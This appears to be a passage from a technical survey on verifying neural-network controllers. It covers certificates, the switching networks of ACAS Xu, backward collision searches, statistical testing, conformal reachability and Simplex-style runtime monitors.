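Control engineers often describe an invariant indirectly, with a function that assigns a number to each state. The function is called a certificate if it meets conditions that guarantee the required behaviour. The standard example is the Lyapunov function, mentioned in the second section. Engineers usually design Lyapunov functions by hand from the physics, but *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes research that trains neural networks to serve as certificates.

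| Required behaviour | Conditions on the certificate |
|---|---|
| Stay safe | Positive at every starting state but at no unsafe state, and still positive after any step from a state where it is positive |
| Settle at a point | Smallest at that point and falling at every step elsewhere (Lyapunov function) |
| Reach a goal | Never negative, and falling by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches the goal (ranking function) |

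The certificate for staying safe is another form of inductive invariant, in which the set consists of the states where the function is positive. Ranking functions prove "eventually" requirements, and the verifier again has to check only one step instead of a long horizon. If the function starts at no more than 1,000 and falls by at least 1 per step, every run reaches the goal within 1,000 steps.

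Training uses only sample states, so the guarantee must come from a solver. The solver checks that the certificate's conditions hold over the whole region, using a complete mathematical model of the system. If they fail at some state, that state can be added to the training examples, and training and checking repeat. A certificate also avoids the need to build a finite model of the system, which may require an enormous number of states.

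Researchers can train a controller at the same time as the certificate. In one approach that Abate describes, the certificate only guarantees that a suitable action exists in every state, and the system must solve an optimisation problem to find it. In another, by Edwards and co-workers, the program learns a controller and a certificate together and verifies that particular controller. If the proof fails, the program can change either the certificate or the controller's behaviour. A verifier that receives a finished network can only look for a better certificate, and the system may still be safe even if it finds none.

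The controllers in Abate's account choose each action from the current state of the system. A recurrent controller also uses its hidden state, so the certificate generally has to include it. Suppose a controller remembers the previous distance h from a line and moves the vehicle to half that distance:

p(t+1) = 0.5 h(t)

h(t+1) = p(t)

If p = 0.1 and h = 1, the next distance is 0.5. The vehicle has moved away from the line, so its distance alone can't serve as a Lyapunov function. The function V = |p| + 0.75|h| can. It falls from 0.85 to 0.575 in this step, and by at least a quarter in every step from any other state:

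0.5|h| + 0.75|p| ≤ 0.75(|p| + 0.75|h|).

A person can find this function by hand when the controller has one hidden number. For a larger recurrent controller, the solver would have to check the conditions for every combination of environment state and hidden state in the region. In the 2026 competition, only two tools could prove the Lyapunov conditions for a quadrotor model with six inputs, and a controller with 128 hidden numbers would add 128 more inputs.

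## What changes when the system switches between regimes?

The invariants in the previous section rely on one update rule that applies at every step. When a system switches between regimes, the rule changes during the run, so a verifier has to work out which rule can apply in which states. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural version consists of 45 networks and a rule for switching between them.

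### The 45 networks of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu protects one aircraft, the ownship, from another, the intruder. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or weak right (a turn of 1.5° per second), or strong left or strong right (3° per second). The original design looks up each advisory in tables of more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, as Clavière, Asselin and colleagues explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the tables, which reduced the storage to about 3 MB.

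Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. The advisory has five possible values, and the designers reduced the time to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. According to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), both quantities are constants within each network. None of the networks is recurrent, but the system stores its last advisory and uses it to select the next network.

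The 45 networks approximate an early prototype, so a fault in them may not exist in the current ACAS Xu. Researchers also use two simpler, related open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal advisories and VCAS for vertical ones, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes as proofs of concept.

### Why 45 separate proofs are not enough

Most work on ACAS Xu examines one network at a time. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced ten properties for checking individual networks, together with the verifier Reluplex. One property requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools, checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) notes that the original checks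 took between seconds and days, and some never finished. By 2023, tools had a limit of 116 seconds per query.

Even these simple properties are easy to misread. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. The paper reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property. Since the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, the property only forbids ranking "clear of conflict" last. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead describes property 2 as forbidding the network to choose "clear of conflict".

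Neither version covers what happens a second later. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead. The network for the previous advisory "weak left" commands a weak right turn, and the network for "weak right" commands a weak left turn. A verifier can prove that each network always commands a turn. But as the system switches between them, the aircraft alternates between left and right, so it flies almost straight at the intruder.

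*Compositional Verification* suggests passing results about individual networks to a model checker that explores the whole system. It reports proofs for 177 regions of ACAS Xu inputs. In 125 of them the network's advisory never changes, and in the other 52 the network never switches to one particular wrong advisory. Outside the proven regions, a sound model checker would have to allow any advisory, including ones the network would never give.

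### When a set of states crosses a switching boundary

To analyse the whole system, a verifier can start with a set of possible positions, compute the next advisory and move the set forward by one second. If the network gives the same advisory throughout the set, the verifier can move the whole set together. If the set crosses a boundary between two advisories, the verifier has to split the set or merge the results.

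Suppose an intruder approaches head-on and the ownship flies at 700 feet per second. For ten seconds, the system commands a weak left turn in one part of the set and a weak right turn in the other. By the end, the ownship has turned 15° and is about 900 feet left or right of its original line. If a collision means coming within 500 feet, both parts are safe when the aircraft pass each other at that moment.

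If a verifier merges the two parts into one box, the box contains every position from 900 feet left to 900 feet right and every heading in between, including states where the aircraft has flown straight into the intruder. Merging also pairs each possible previous advisory with positions that belong to the other, so the verifier runs networks on states where they would never be active.

Splitting avoids both errors, but each part may cross another boundary at the next step. Five possible advisories per step allow up to 9,765,625 (5¹⁰) advisory sequences after ten steps, and an encounter can last more than two minutes. Many of these sequences may be impossible, but the verifier has to rule them out.

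A compromise is to merge only sets with the same last advisory. This leaves at most five sets per step, and the last advisory determines which network to use for each. Merging still loses information, because an aircraft that turned left and one that turned right may both have "clear of conflict" as their last advisory. The merged set then again includes an aircraft that never turned. Larger sets also cross more boundaries, so the error from one merge can make further merges necessary.

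Switches that follow a clock are easier to verify. If the time to loss of vertical separation starts at 75 seconds and falls by one second per step, the verifier can compute in advance which five networks could be active at each step. If the starting time is known only approximately, different parts of the set of possible states may switch at different steps.

Forward analyses have so far covered limited cases. Clavière and colleagues compute bounds on the aircraft's motion at every instant and use the previous command to select the next network. Their ACAS Xu model has both aircraft at the same altitude, at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and covers 20 seconds. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports safety proofs for two simplified systems. The horizontal system, HCAS, has fewer and smaller networks than ACAS Xu, and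 its proof also assumes fixed speeds. That proof took 227 hours of processor time, mostly to analyse the networks on 74 million small regions.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the full system safe for all permitted speeds and starting positions. They searched backwards from possible collisions for a path to the start of an encounter. They define an encounter as starting more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) from the intruder, outside the system's range. They count it as a collision when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left.

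Bak and Tran's assumptions all favour the system. They assume that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. They also check for collisions only once per second.

One method avoids reasoning about the networks' layers by rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to a network. Each network then has a finite number of possible inputs in the system's range, and a program can run it on every one. With steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5° for heading, the possible collisions fall into 1,267,200 groups. That count accounts for five options for the last advisory and two for whether the vertical separation is changing.

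For each group, the procedure reverses one second of motion. This calculation is exact because the last advisory determines the turn rate. To find which network could have issued that advisory, the procedure runs all five networks, one for each possible previous advisory, on every rounded state in the set. It keeps only the states where the network gives the required advisory, splits the set where necessary and goes back another second. A branch ends when no state remains, and the procedure reports a collision if a branch reaches the start of an encounter.

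The search still branches when run backwards, but many branches end quickly because few networks would have given the required advisory there. If every branch ends, the system with rounded inputs is safe. This result doesn't automatically hold for the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs, so Bak and Tran replay each collision on the original system and use finer rounding if it doesn't happen there.

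The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. They describe four in detail.

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the slow ownship can't get away |
| 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | The ownship has already left the intruder's path, and the system turns it back |
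| 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | The system keeps turning the ownship right until the collision |
| 111 | 390 | 159 s | The advisory suddenly changes from weak left to strong right |

In the second case, the ownship would have been safe without the system. The third run passed through ten of the 45 networks as the previous advisory changed and the time to loss of vertical separation fell from 75 seconds to zero. In this speed range, the rounded system was safe when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, so an analysis of only same-altitude flight would have missed the problem. The final distance in the collision was 498.5 feet, just under the 500-foot limit.

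The fourth run shows an unintended switch. The network receives the intruder's direction as an angle between −180° and 180°. Both extremes mean directly behind the ownship, but numerically they are as far apart as two inputs can be. When the intruder crosses behind the ownship, the angle jumps from one extreme to the other, and the advisory jumps too. Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause of the collision.

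Random simulation finds such cases much less reliably than the backward search. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters at equal altitude and found an average of about 17 collisions per 1.5 million. Another 150 million encounters with changing vertical separation produced only about seven collisions in total. The fastest ownship in those collisions flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search had found a collision at 964 feet per second.

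The method could prove safety under narrower conditions. With an ownship speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, it checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no collision in the rounded system. For the two fixed speeds in the earlier HCAS study, it took 61 seconds, even though the networks were larger. But the HCAS method can also take sensor errors and pilot delay into account, so the running times are for different tasks.

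### One invariant for several networks

If all the networks keep the system inside the same safe set, the order of the switches doesn't matter for safety. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) apply this idea to VCAS, which issues vertical advisories and has a separate network for each previous advisory. They start from a control envelope, a rule that lists the safe actions in each state without choosing among them. Jeannin and co-workers had already used an inductive invariant to prove that an aircraft that stays within a certain envelope avoids collisions for an unlimited time.

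The remaining step is to check that each network chooses an action within the envelope from every state in the invariant. This involves only a single run of one network, so an ordinary verifier can do most of the checking. But the conditions contain products of variables and many separate cases, and expanding them directly could produce up to 39 trillion standard queries. Teuber and colleagues reduce this to about 19,000 by grouping cases that share the same inputs. They also check apparent counterexamples exactly, because a linear approximation alone would have wrongly rejected one of the networks.

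They examined eight networks with 270 ReLUs each, for an intruder in level flight and between 6 and 40 seconds before a possible collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 58 min |
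| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 32 min |

In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network changes the advisory to a descent at the same rate, and six seconds later the aircraft are too close.

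The two positive results do not make the whole system safe, because a network that passes can still issue an advisory that activates a network that did not pass. Teuber and colleagues also left out "clear of conflict" advisories. When the intruder was climbing or descending, they found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

Some of the counterexamples may never occur in practice, because the check covers every state in the invariant, including some that the system may be unable to reach with that particular previous advisory. Bak and Tran's collisions don't have this problem, since each one starts outside the system's range and continues to the collision.

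### Requirements that change with the regime

A switch can also change what counts as correct. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, point out what happens if a single specification has to cover all regimes. For a network f with input sets X₁, X₂, … and allowed outputs Y₁, Y₂, …, it becomes

f(X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ …) ⊆ Y₁ ∩ Y₂ ∩ … .

The network's output for every input must be acceptable in all regimes. Suppose a car's acceleration command must lie in [0, 1] while cruising and in [−1, −0.2] while braking. No number lies in both ranges, so no network can satisfy the specification. If cruising allowed [−0.5, 1], the ranges would overlap in [−0.5, −0.2], but a car that met the specification would then have to brake gently all the time.

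The obvious remedy is a separate requirement for each regime:

f(X_cruise) ⊆ [0, 1] and f(X_brake) ⊆ [−1, −0.2].

This works only if the inputs reveal the regime. If the network receives only the car's speed, and 20 metres per second can occur in both regimes, then f(20) would have to lie in both ranges. The network needs another input that identifies the regime, or a memory from which it can infer the regime. ACAS Xu avoids this problem for its previous advisory because the system stores that advisory explicitly.

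A recurrent network may have to infer the regime from earlier inputs, such as a warning sign that is no longer visible. The specification should use the true regime from a model of the environment, and the verifier then has to determine which hidden states can occur together with it. If the specification instead read the regime from the hidden state, as in the third section, and required the car to brake whenever that state represents "braking", a network that never recognises the braking regime would satisfy the requirement without ever braking.

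The specification must also allow the network some time to notice a change. Let b mean that the car is in the braking regime and u be the command. The formula

□(b → ◇≤₂ u ≤ −0.2)

leaves the same gap as the rule for the drifting aircraft in the fourth section, since a car that brakes at only every third step satisfies it. A stricter version is

□((b ∧ ○b ∧ ○○b) → ○○(u ≤ −0.2)),

which requires a braking command at every step from the third onwards. Even then, at 30 metres per second, two steps of half a second each take the car 30 metres closer to the obstacle.

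### Repeating the proof while the system runs

Instead of covering all regimes in advance, a verifier can check the current one during operation. Wei and Liu propose verifying

fₜ(X(t)) ⊆ Y(t)

at every time step t, before the system uses the network's output. X(t) might contain small variations of the current camera image, which is a far smaller set than all the images the camera could ever record. The index on f means that the weights may change too, for example when a network that predicts other drivers' movements adapts to a particular driver.

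Verifiers are usually too slow to start over after every change, so Wei and Liu reuse results from earlier verification. If the new input set lies inside the old one, the old proof still holds. If the set has moved slightly, the verifier keeps the previous division into cases and updates only the bounds. When only the last layer's weights change, it reuses the bounds for all earlier layers.

Sometimes an old proof has enough margin to cover an update to the network's weights, so the verifier doesn't need to compute new bounds. Suppose the last hidden neuron always lies between 0 and 2, the output is 0.9 times its value, and the output must not exceed 2. The output is then at most 1.8, and any weight between 0 and 1 would be acceptable. After an update, the verifier only has to check that the new weight is in that range. Wei and Liu report that such shortcuts speed up verification by up to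 100 times for feed-forward ReLU networks.

The shortcuts depend on gradual change, but a switch between regimes is often abrupt. When only the requirements change, the verifier can compare its existing bounds with the new limits. If the inputs jump as well, it may have to start again just when the system needs a decision. ACAS Xu issues an advisory every second, while the 2023 competition allowed tools 116 seconds for one query. Those queries, however, cover much larger input sets than a check at a single moment in flight would.

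Proving that the current step is safe also doesn't guarantee that a safe action will exist at the next step. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it switches from cruising to braking 20 metres from an obstacle, it will crash, even though every command may have passed its own check. Preventing this requires a specification that makes the car brake earlier, for example one derived from an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that the car never leaves once it is inside. If the network's weights change, the verifier has to check the invariant again, because the new network may take the car out of that set.

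When a check fails, Wei and Liu's rule is to stop the process and repair the network, but they leave the repair to future work. A robot arm may be able to wait, but an aircraft in flight needs another controller that is ready to take over. When the input is a camera image, nobody has labelled the current image, so the verifier can show that small changes would not affect the network's answer, but not that the answer is correct.

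### Replacing the switch with something a tool accepts

Engineers can also rewrite a system with several regimes into a form that existing tools can handle. Ladner and colleagues describe a simple case, the database-index benchmark from the second section. In it, one larger network replaces a tree of networks in which one network selects which other network predicts where the database stores a record.

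The larger network cannot always copy the tree exactly. Suppose one network predicts position 499 for keys just below a boundary, and the next predicts 503 for keys just above it. The tree's output jumps from 499 to 503, but a ReLU network is continuous and has to pass through the values in between. A proof about the larger network therefore does not apply to a database that still uses the tree. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a user could describe the switch as separate cases, if the verifier can handle them.

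Another approach replaces the network with a table. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) verifies behaviour trees, which are controllers that choose each action by evaluating a tree of conditions. Some of the actions may come from a neural network. If the network's inputs are integers within fixed limits, BehaVerify runs it on every possible combination and records the outputs in a table. A conventional model checker then explores the tree, the table and the environment together, so switches between branches of the tree need no special treatment.

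Serbinowska and colleagues tested this on a drone that flies over a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network receives four integers, the coordinates of the drone and its goal, and chooses one of four directions or no move. The table therefore has 10,000 rows. They trained two networks, each with 1,000 hidden neurons. One reached 100% accuracy on the training data and the other reached 99.95%.

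For each network, the model checker proved in about a second that the drone never enters an obstacle. It also checked whether the drone always reaches its goal eventually, unless the goal lies inside an obstacle. The perfect network passed in 9 seconds. The other failed after 33 seconds, when the checker found a run in which the drone stops and the network keeps outputting an action that makes no progress. If the training data contained all 10,000 combinations, an accuracy of 99.95% would mean only five wrong answers, but a single wrong answer can trap the drone forever.

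The results are exact for these networks, and the number of neurons hardly matters because the model checker uses a table of the network's inputs and outputs instead of the network itself. But the table grows quickly with the number of possible inputs. With 100 values for each of the four inputs instead of 10, it would have 100 million rows. A table for one ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, would have ten billion rows with 100 values per input. BehaVerify can also describe the network's layers with formulas, but Serbinowska and colleagues did not use those modes in these experiments.

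The opposite approach introduces regimes to make a complicated system easier to analyse. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, train a small network to imitate the equations of a physical system. If the network uses ReLUs, each on/off pattern applies in a region with flat sides, where the motion follows a linear rule. The result is a hybrid automaton, a model with finitely many modes, different motion in each, and conditions for switching between them. Tools for such automata have existed for years.

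For example, the one-neuron model

dx/dt = 1 − 2 ReLU(x)

has two modes. While x is negative, it rises at a constant rate of 1. Once x is positive, its rate is 1 − 2x, so it slows down and approaches 0.5. If x starts somewhere between −1 and −0.5, it reaches the boundary after between 0.5 and 1 second. During that half second, part of the set is in one mode and part in the other, and the tool has to keep track of both.

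The network only approximates the original equations, so a solver must first prove a limit on the error throughout the region of interest. If the error in the rate of change never exceeds 0.1, for example, the automaton adds an unknown disturbance of up to 0.1 to that rate. The automaton then includes every run of the original system, so a safety proof for the automaton also holds for that system. If the solver finds an error above the limit, training and checking repeat, as they do for certificates.

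Edwards and colleagues compare ReLU models with models that use step or sigmoid functions. Step functions give each mode a constant rate of motion, which makes the model easier to analyse but usually less precise. Sigmoid functions are smooth and create no modes, but the resulting equations are non-linear and need different tools. A larger ReLU network can usually reduce the error, but each additional neuron can double the number of modes, so the tool has more boundaries at which to split its sets.

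## What guarantees remain when a full proof is out of reach?

When exact searches time out and approximate bounds are too loose, engineers can still make weaker claims. They can estimate how often a network chooses a wrong action, test complete runs of the system, or add a monitor that takes control from the network in time. Each guarantee depends on assumptions about how the system will be used.

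### The share of hidden states that lead to a wrong action

RNN-ProVe, Marzari and Marchesini's method, examines one situation at a time, such as a robot standing next to an obstacle. The current observation is fixed, but the hidden state can vary with the route the robot took to get there. RNN-ProVe estimates the share of feasible hidden states from which the agent chooses an unwanted action.

The method draws hidden vectors at random from the whole range, discards those that the classifier described in the third section rejects as infeasible, and runs the network on the rest. In a 4×4 grid, it drew a million vectors and kept 127,359, and 1.42% of those it kept led to a collision.

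This estimate can be wrong because the sample is finite or because the classifier makes mistakes. For the first error, a sample of N accepted states gives the share to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The same formula gives the number of labelled examples needed to measure the classifier's error rate. The total margin is that error rate plus the two sampling margins. If the classifier is 99% accurate, a total margin of 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence requires about 10,400 examples in each of the two samples.

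In the single-agent tests, the agents had to avoid collisions. In the multi-agent task, two agents had to push a large box together, and each was supposed to push whenever it stood in front of the box.

| Task | Hidden numbers per agent | Unwanted actions | Margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 grid | 4 | 1.42% | 1.00 points |
| Navigation, 8×8 grid | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 points |
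| Navigation, 16×16 grid | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61 points |
| Box pushing, 10×10 grid | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 points |
| Box pushing, 20×20 grid | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 points |

Each estimate took less than 0.05 seconds. An adapted version of Ko and colleagues' linear bounds took 17.5 minutes to give 13.01% for the 8×8 grid, and timed out after 45 minutes on the 16×16 grid. But in three of the five rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be zero or more than twice the reported value.

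In the box-pushing task, RNN-ProVe checks each agent separately and reports the worse result. The team may fail more often than that. If each agent failed in 1.7% of cases, at least one would fail in up to 3.4%.

The published theorem also covers a different quantity from the table. It limits the error in the unwanted states' share of all hidden vectors, feasible or not, while the table gives their share of the vectors the classifier accepted. In the 8×8 grid, the classifier accepted 11% of the vectors, so the table's 13.37% is about 1.5% of all hidden vectors. The difference of almost 12 points is far larger than the stated margin.

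The sampling argument still holds for the accepted vectors, but the classifier's mistakes matter more because wrongly accepted vectors make up a larger share of this smaller set. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of all vectors and accepted 11% in total, one in eleven accepted vectors would be infeasible. In the 4×4 grid, where Marzari and Marchesini could determine the feasible states exactly, using the states the classifier accepted instead changed the result only from 1.44% to 1.43%. Nobody has made that comparison for the larger tasks.

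The share counts every feasible vector equally, however often it occurs in service, so even an exact share would not be the probability of a failure. At a reading of 0.8, the alarm from the first section sounds if its hidden state exceeds 0.7. If the feasible states fill the range from 0 to 1, the share that sets it off is 30%. But in a plant where earlier readings never exceed 0.5, the hidden state is always 0, and a reading of 0.8 never sets off the alarm. After eight to ten readings of 0.6, the hidden state is between 0.8 and 1, and a reading of 0.8 always does.

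A new sensor or a different building can produce histories that never occurred in training, and the classifier may then reject the hidden states that cause problems. An attacker who controls the observations can steer the agent towards a bad state even if such states are rare.

This kind of guarantee also cannot rule out very rare failures. Reducing the sampling margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about three million accepted states, and more sampling would not remove the classifier's error. In the 16×16 grid, that error was 1.64%, more than half of the total margin.

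### Three thousand runs without a failure

Engineers can also use statistical model checking, in which they run the whole system many times, with its memory and its environment, and record whether each run meets the specification. Vengertsev and Sherman used this kind of random sampling for their temporal properties. *SMC-ES* (2026) gives the usual guarantee that if the procedure finds no counterexample, then with confidence at least 1 − δ, a random run fails with probability at most ε.

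If each run fails with probability p, N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.1% and N = 2,995, this is just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 2,995 runs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1% or higher, at least 95% of such test series would contain a failure. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) gives the general upper limit on the failure rate after N runs without a failure as 1 − δ^(1/N), where 1 − δ is the confidence level.

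| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Runs needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total to support the 0.1% claim. The tester also has to set the number of runs in advance. Anyone who keeps testing until 2,995 runs in a row succeed can no longer claim 95% confidence.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents whose vendors don't reveal how they work. The test needs only inputs and outputs, so a recurrent network is no harder to test than a feed-forward one. A run counts as failed if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, because otherwise an agent that ended every run immediately would look perfectly safe.

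When some runs fail, they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact for any number of runs. The usual normal approximation is unreliable near zero. After 20 runs without a failure, it gives a failure rate of 0% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval is another common choice, but in the tests of *SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking temporal properties, it contained the true value one or two percentage points less often than its stated confidence level.

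These calculations require independent runs from the same distribution, so GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each run and draw a new starting state and new noise. For a network with memory, the test therefore covers only runs that start afresh. If each test run lasts one minute, the result doesn't cover the second minute of a longer run, which begins with the hidden state left by the first. The steps of a single run aren't independent either, since each depends on the previous ones, so 3,000 steps don't count as 3,000 runs.

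GS and colleagues repeat the test at many levels of sensor and actuator noise, and each result applies only to the level tested. With 100 levels tested at 95% confidence each, some of the results could easily be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all 100 results, a tester could require 99.95% for each, which raises the runs needed per level for the 0.1% claim from 2,995 to about 7,600.

The alarm example shows what random testing can miss. As the first section explained, if the readings lie between 0 and 0.7, the alarm cannot sound within five steps but can sound at the sixth. If a tester draws the six readings independently and uniformly from that range, the alarm sounds only when all six are close to 0.7, which happens in about one run in 1.3 million. A tester who does 3,000 runs has a 99.8% chance of never seeing the alarm sound, and the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% would be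 correct. But a sensor stuck at 0.7 triggers the alarm every time, and an attacker can do the same. An exact verifier finds this input at once, however unlikely it is.

### Regions that probably contain the whole run

Conformal prediction uses recorded runs to calculate how far a model's predictions may be off. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit a simple model to one batch of runs. They then give the model the starting state and commands of each run in a second batch, scale its prediction error at each step by the typical error at that step, and record the largest scaled error for each run. They add one of the largest of these values, as a safety margin, to the model's reachable set at every step. If the enlarged sets avoid the unsafe region, a run is safe as long as it stays inside them.

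The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ over the choice of the second batch, a new run stays inside the sets at every step with probability at least 1 − α. If α and δ are both 5%, the second batch needs at least 59 runs. The formula is the same as for the table above, so α = 0.1% again takes 2,995. The length of the runs doesn't affect the number needed, since each run contributes only its worst error, but the sets generally widen over time.

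Many conformal methods give weaker guarantees than this. The standard version guarantees coverage only on average over all the batches of runs that might have been recorded. With 100 runs and a target of 95%, Huang and colleagues calculate a 43.6% chance that the sets from a single batch cover less than 95% of new runs. Other methods set a separate limit for each step. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that this is not enough for a whole run, because errors at different steps can be correlated in any way. One remedy is to add up the failure probabilities, but then each step of a 50-step run may fail in only 0.1% of runs if the whole run is to stay inside its limits with probability 95%.

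Huang and colleagues allow for every command within the controller's limits, so they don't need to know how a recurrent controller stores its memory. But their sets then include runs in which the controller steers the wrong way throughout, so the sets may be too large to show that a good controller is safe.

The formal guarantee also applies only to the starting states and the controller that produced the second batch of runs. In experiments with two small systems, the sets still contained more than 99% of runs on average after the starting states and controller had both changed. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how they define the prediction error, which a new controller affects only through inaccuracies in the model as long as the disturbances keep the same distribution.

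If conditions change, a statistician can give some recorded runs more weight than others. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for rules in temporal logic. Suppose it rained in 10% of the recorded runs but will rain in half of the runs in service. Each rainy run then gets a weight of 5, and each dry run a weight of about 0.56. Reweighting cannot help with snow if none of the recorded runs had any.

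### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers can limit the harm a network can cause without predicting what it will do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design in which a monitor switches between a capable controller that has no guarantee and a simple safe controller. The capable controller can be a chain of perception, reasoning and planning, as in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). The proof doesn't involve the capable controller's hidden state, because the monitor uses only the state of the physical system and the action that controller proposes.

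The proof has to cover the fallback instead. Engineers must show which states the simple controller can recover from without an accident, how long recovery takes, and that the monitor always switches while the system is still in one of those states. The car in the previous section, for example, needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If the monitor checks every half second, it has to hand over while at least 30 metres remain, because the car may travel another 5 metres before the next check.

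Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They used two versions of a conventional path-following controller as fallbacks, one for 1 metre per second and one for 1.5. They first proved that, within a small region around the path, the fallback always brings the robot closer to it. Then they divided the other states into cells and accepted a cell if every run from it stayed within 1 metre of the path and entered the small region within 3.5 seconds. They repeated this for different ranges of path curvature. They did the calculation in advance, which took about 100 minutes per version, so the monitor only has to look up the cells for the curvatures ahead.

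If the path ahead has several curvatures, the monitor requires the robot's state to be in the accepted cells for all of them. Jäger and colleagues prove recovery separately for each curvature, which doesn't guarantee recovery if the curvature changes on the way, although they say it does. While the robot recovers on a left-hand bend, it may enter a state that is not accepted for the right-hand bend that follows. Ruling this out would require a set of states that the robot cannot leave under any of the curvatures.

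In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres in 4,000 runs, even though the path's curvature varied. They repeated the test with the real robot on circular tracks and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted the robot's position.

| Prediction | Interventions | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
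|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

Predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in the simulations. The real robot needed 0.75 seconds because its wheels slip and its motors respond late, and the equations leave out both effects. Jäger and colleagues found this longer safety margin by trial, so the proof doesn't cover it. If the 70 interventions count as independent, they support a failure rate below 4.2% per intervention at 95% confidence.

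The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds across 81,749 decisions, while the robot has 50 milliseconds for each step. The longest time observed isn't a proven upper limit, though, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal analysis of the timing.

Finally, the monitor supervised a neural network that had learned to drive from recordings of a human operator. In three runs on an urban track, predicting 0.6 seconds ahead, the monitor intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. This shows that the design can work in practice, but three runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

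Some monitors have no proven fallback. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested one on a simulated F-16 whose throttle a neural network controls. The requirement was that the airspeed stay close to its target during the last seconds of each run. The monitor predicts the airspeed six steps ahead and changes the throttle if the requirement is at risk. In the hardest test, the airspeed had to stay within 2% of its target for five seconds, and the share of successful runs rose from 60% to 95%.

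That result comes from only 20 runs per version, so a failure rate of up to 22% is compatible with it. Beirami and Islam also measured prediction errors under normal conditions rather than in the hardest test, and chose limits that may be wrong 30% of the time at each step. If no throttle setting meets the requirement, the monitor picks the one that comes closest, which may not be safe.

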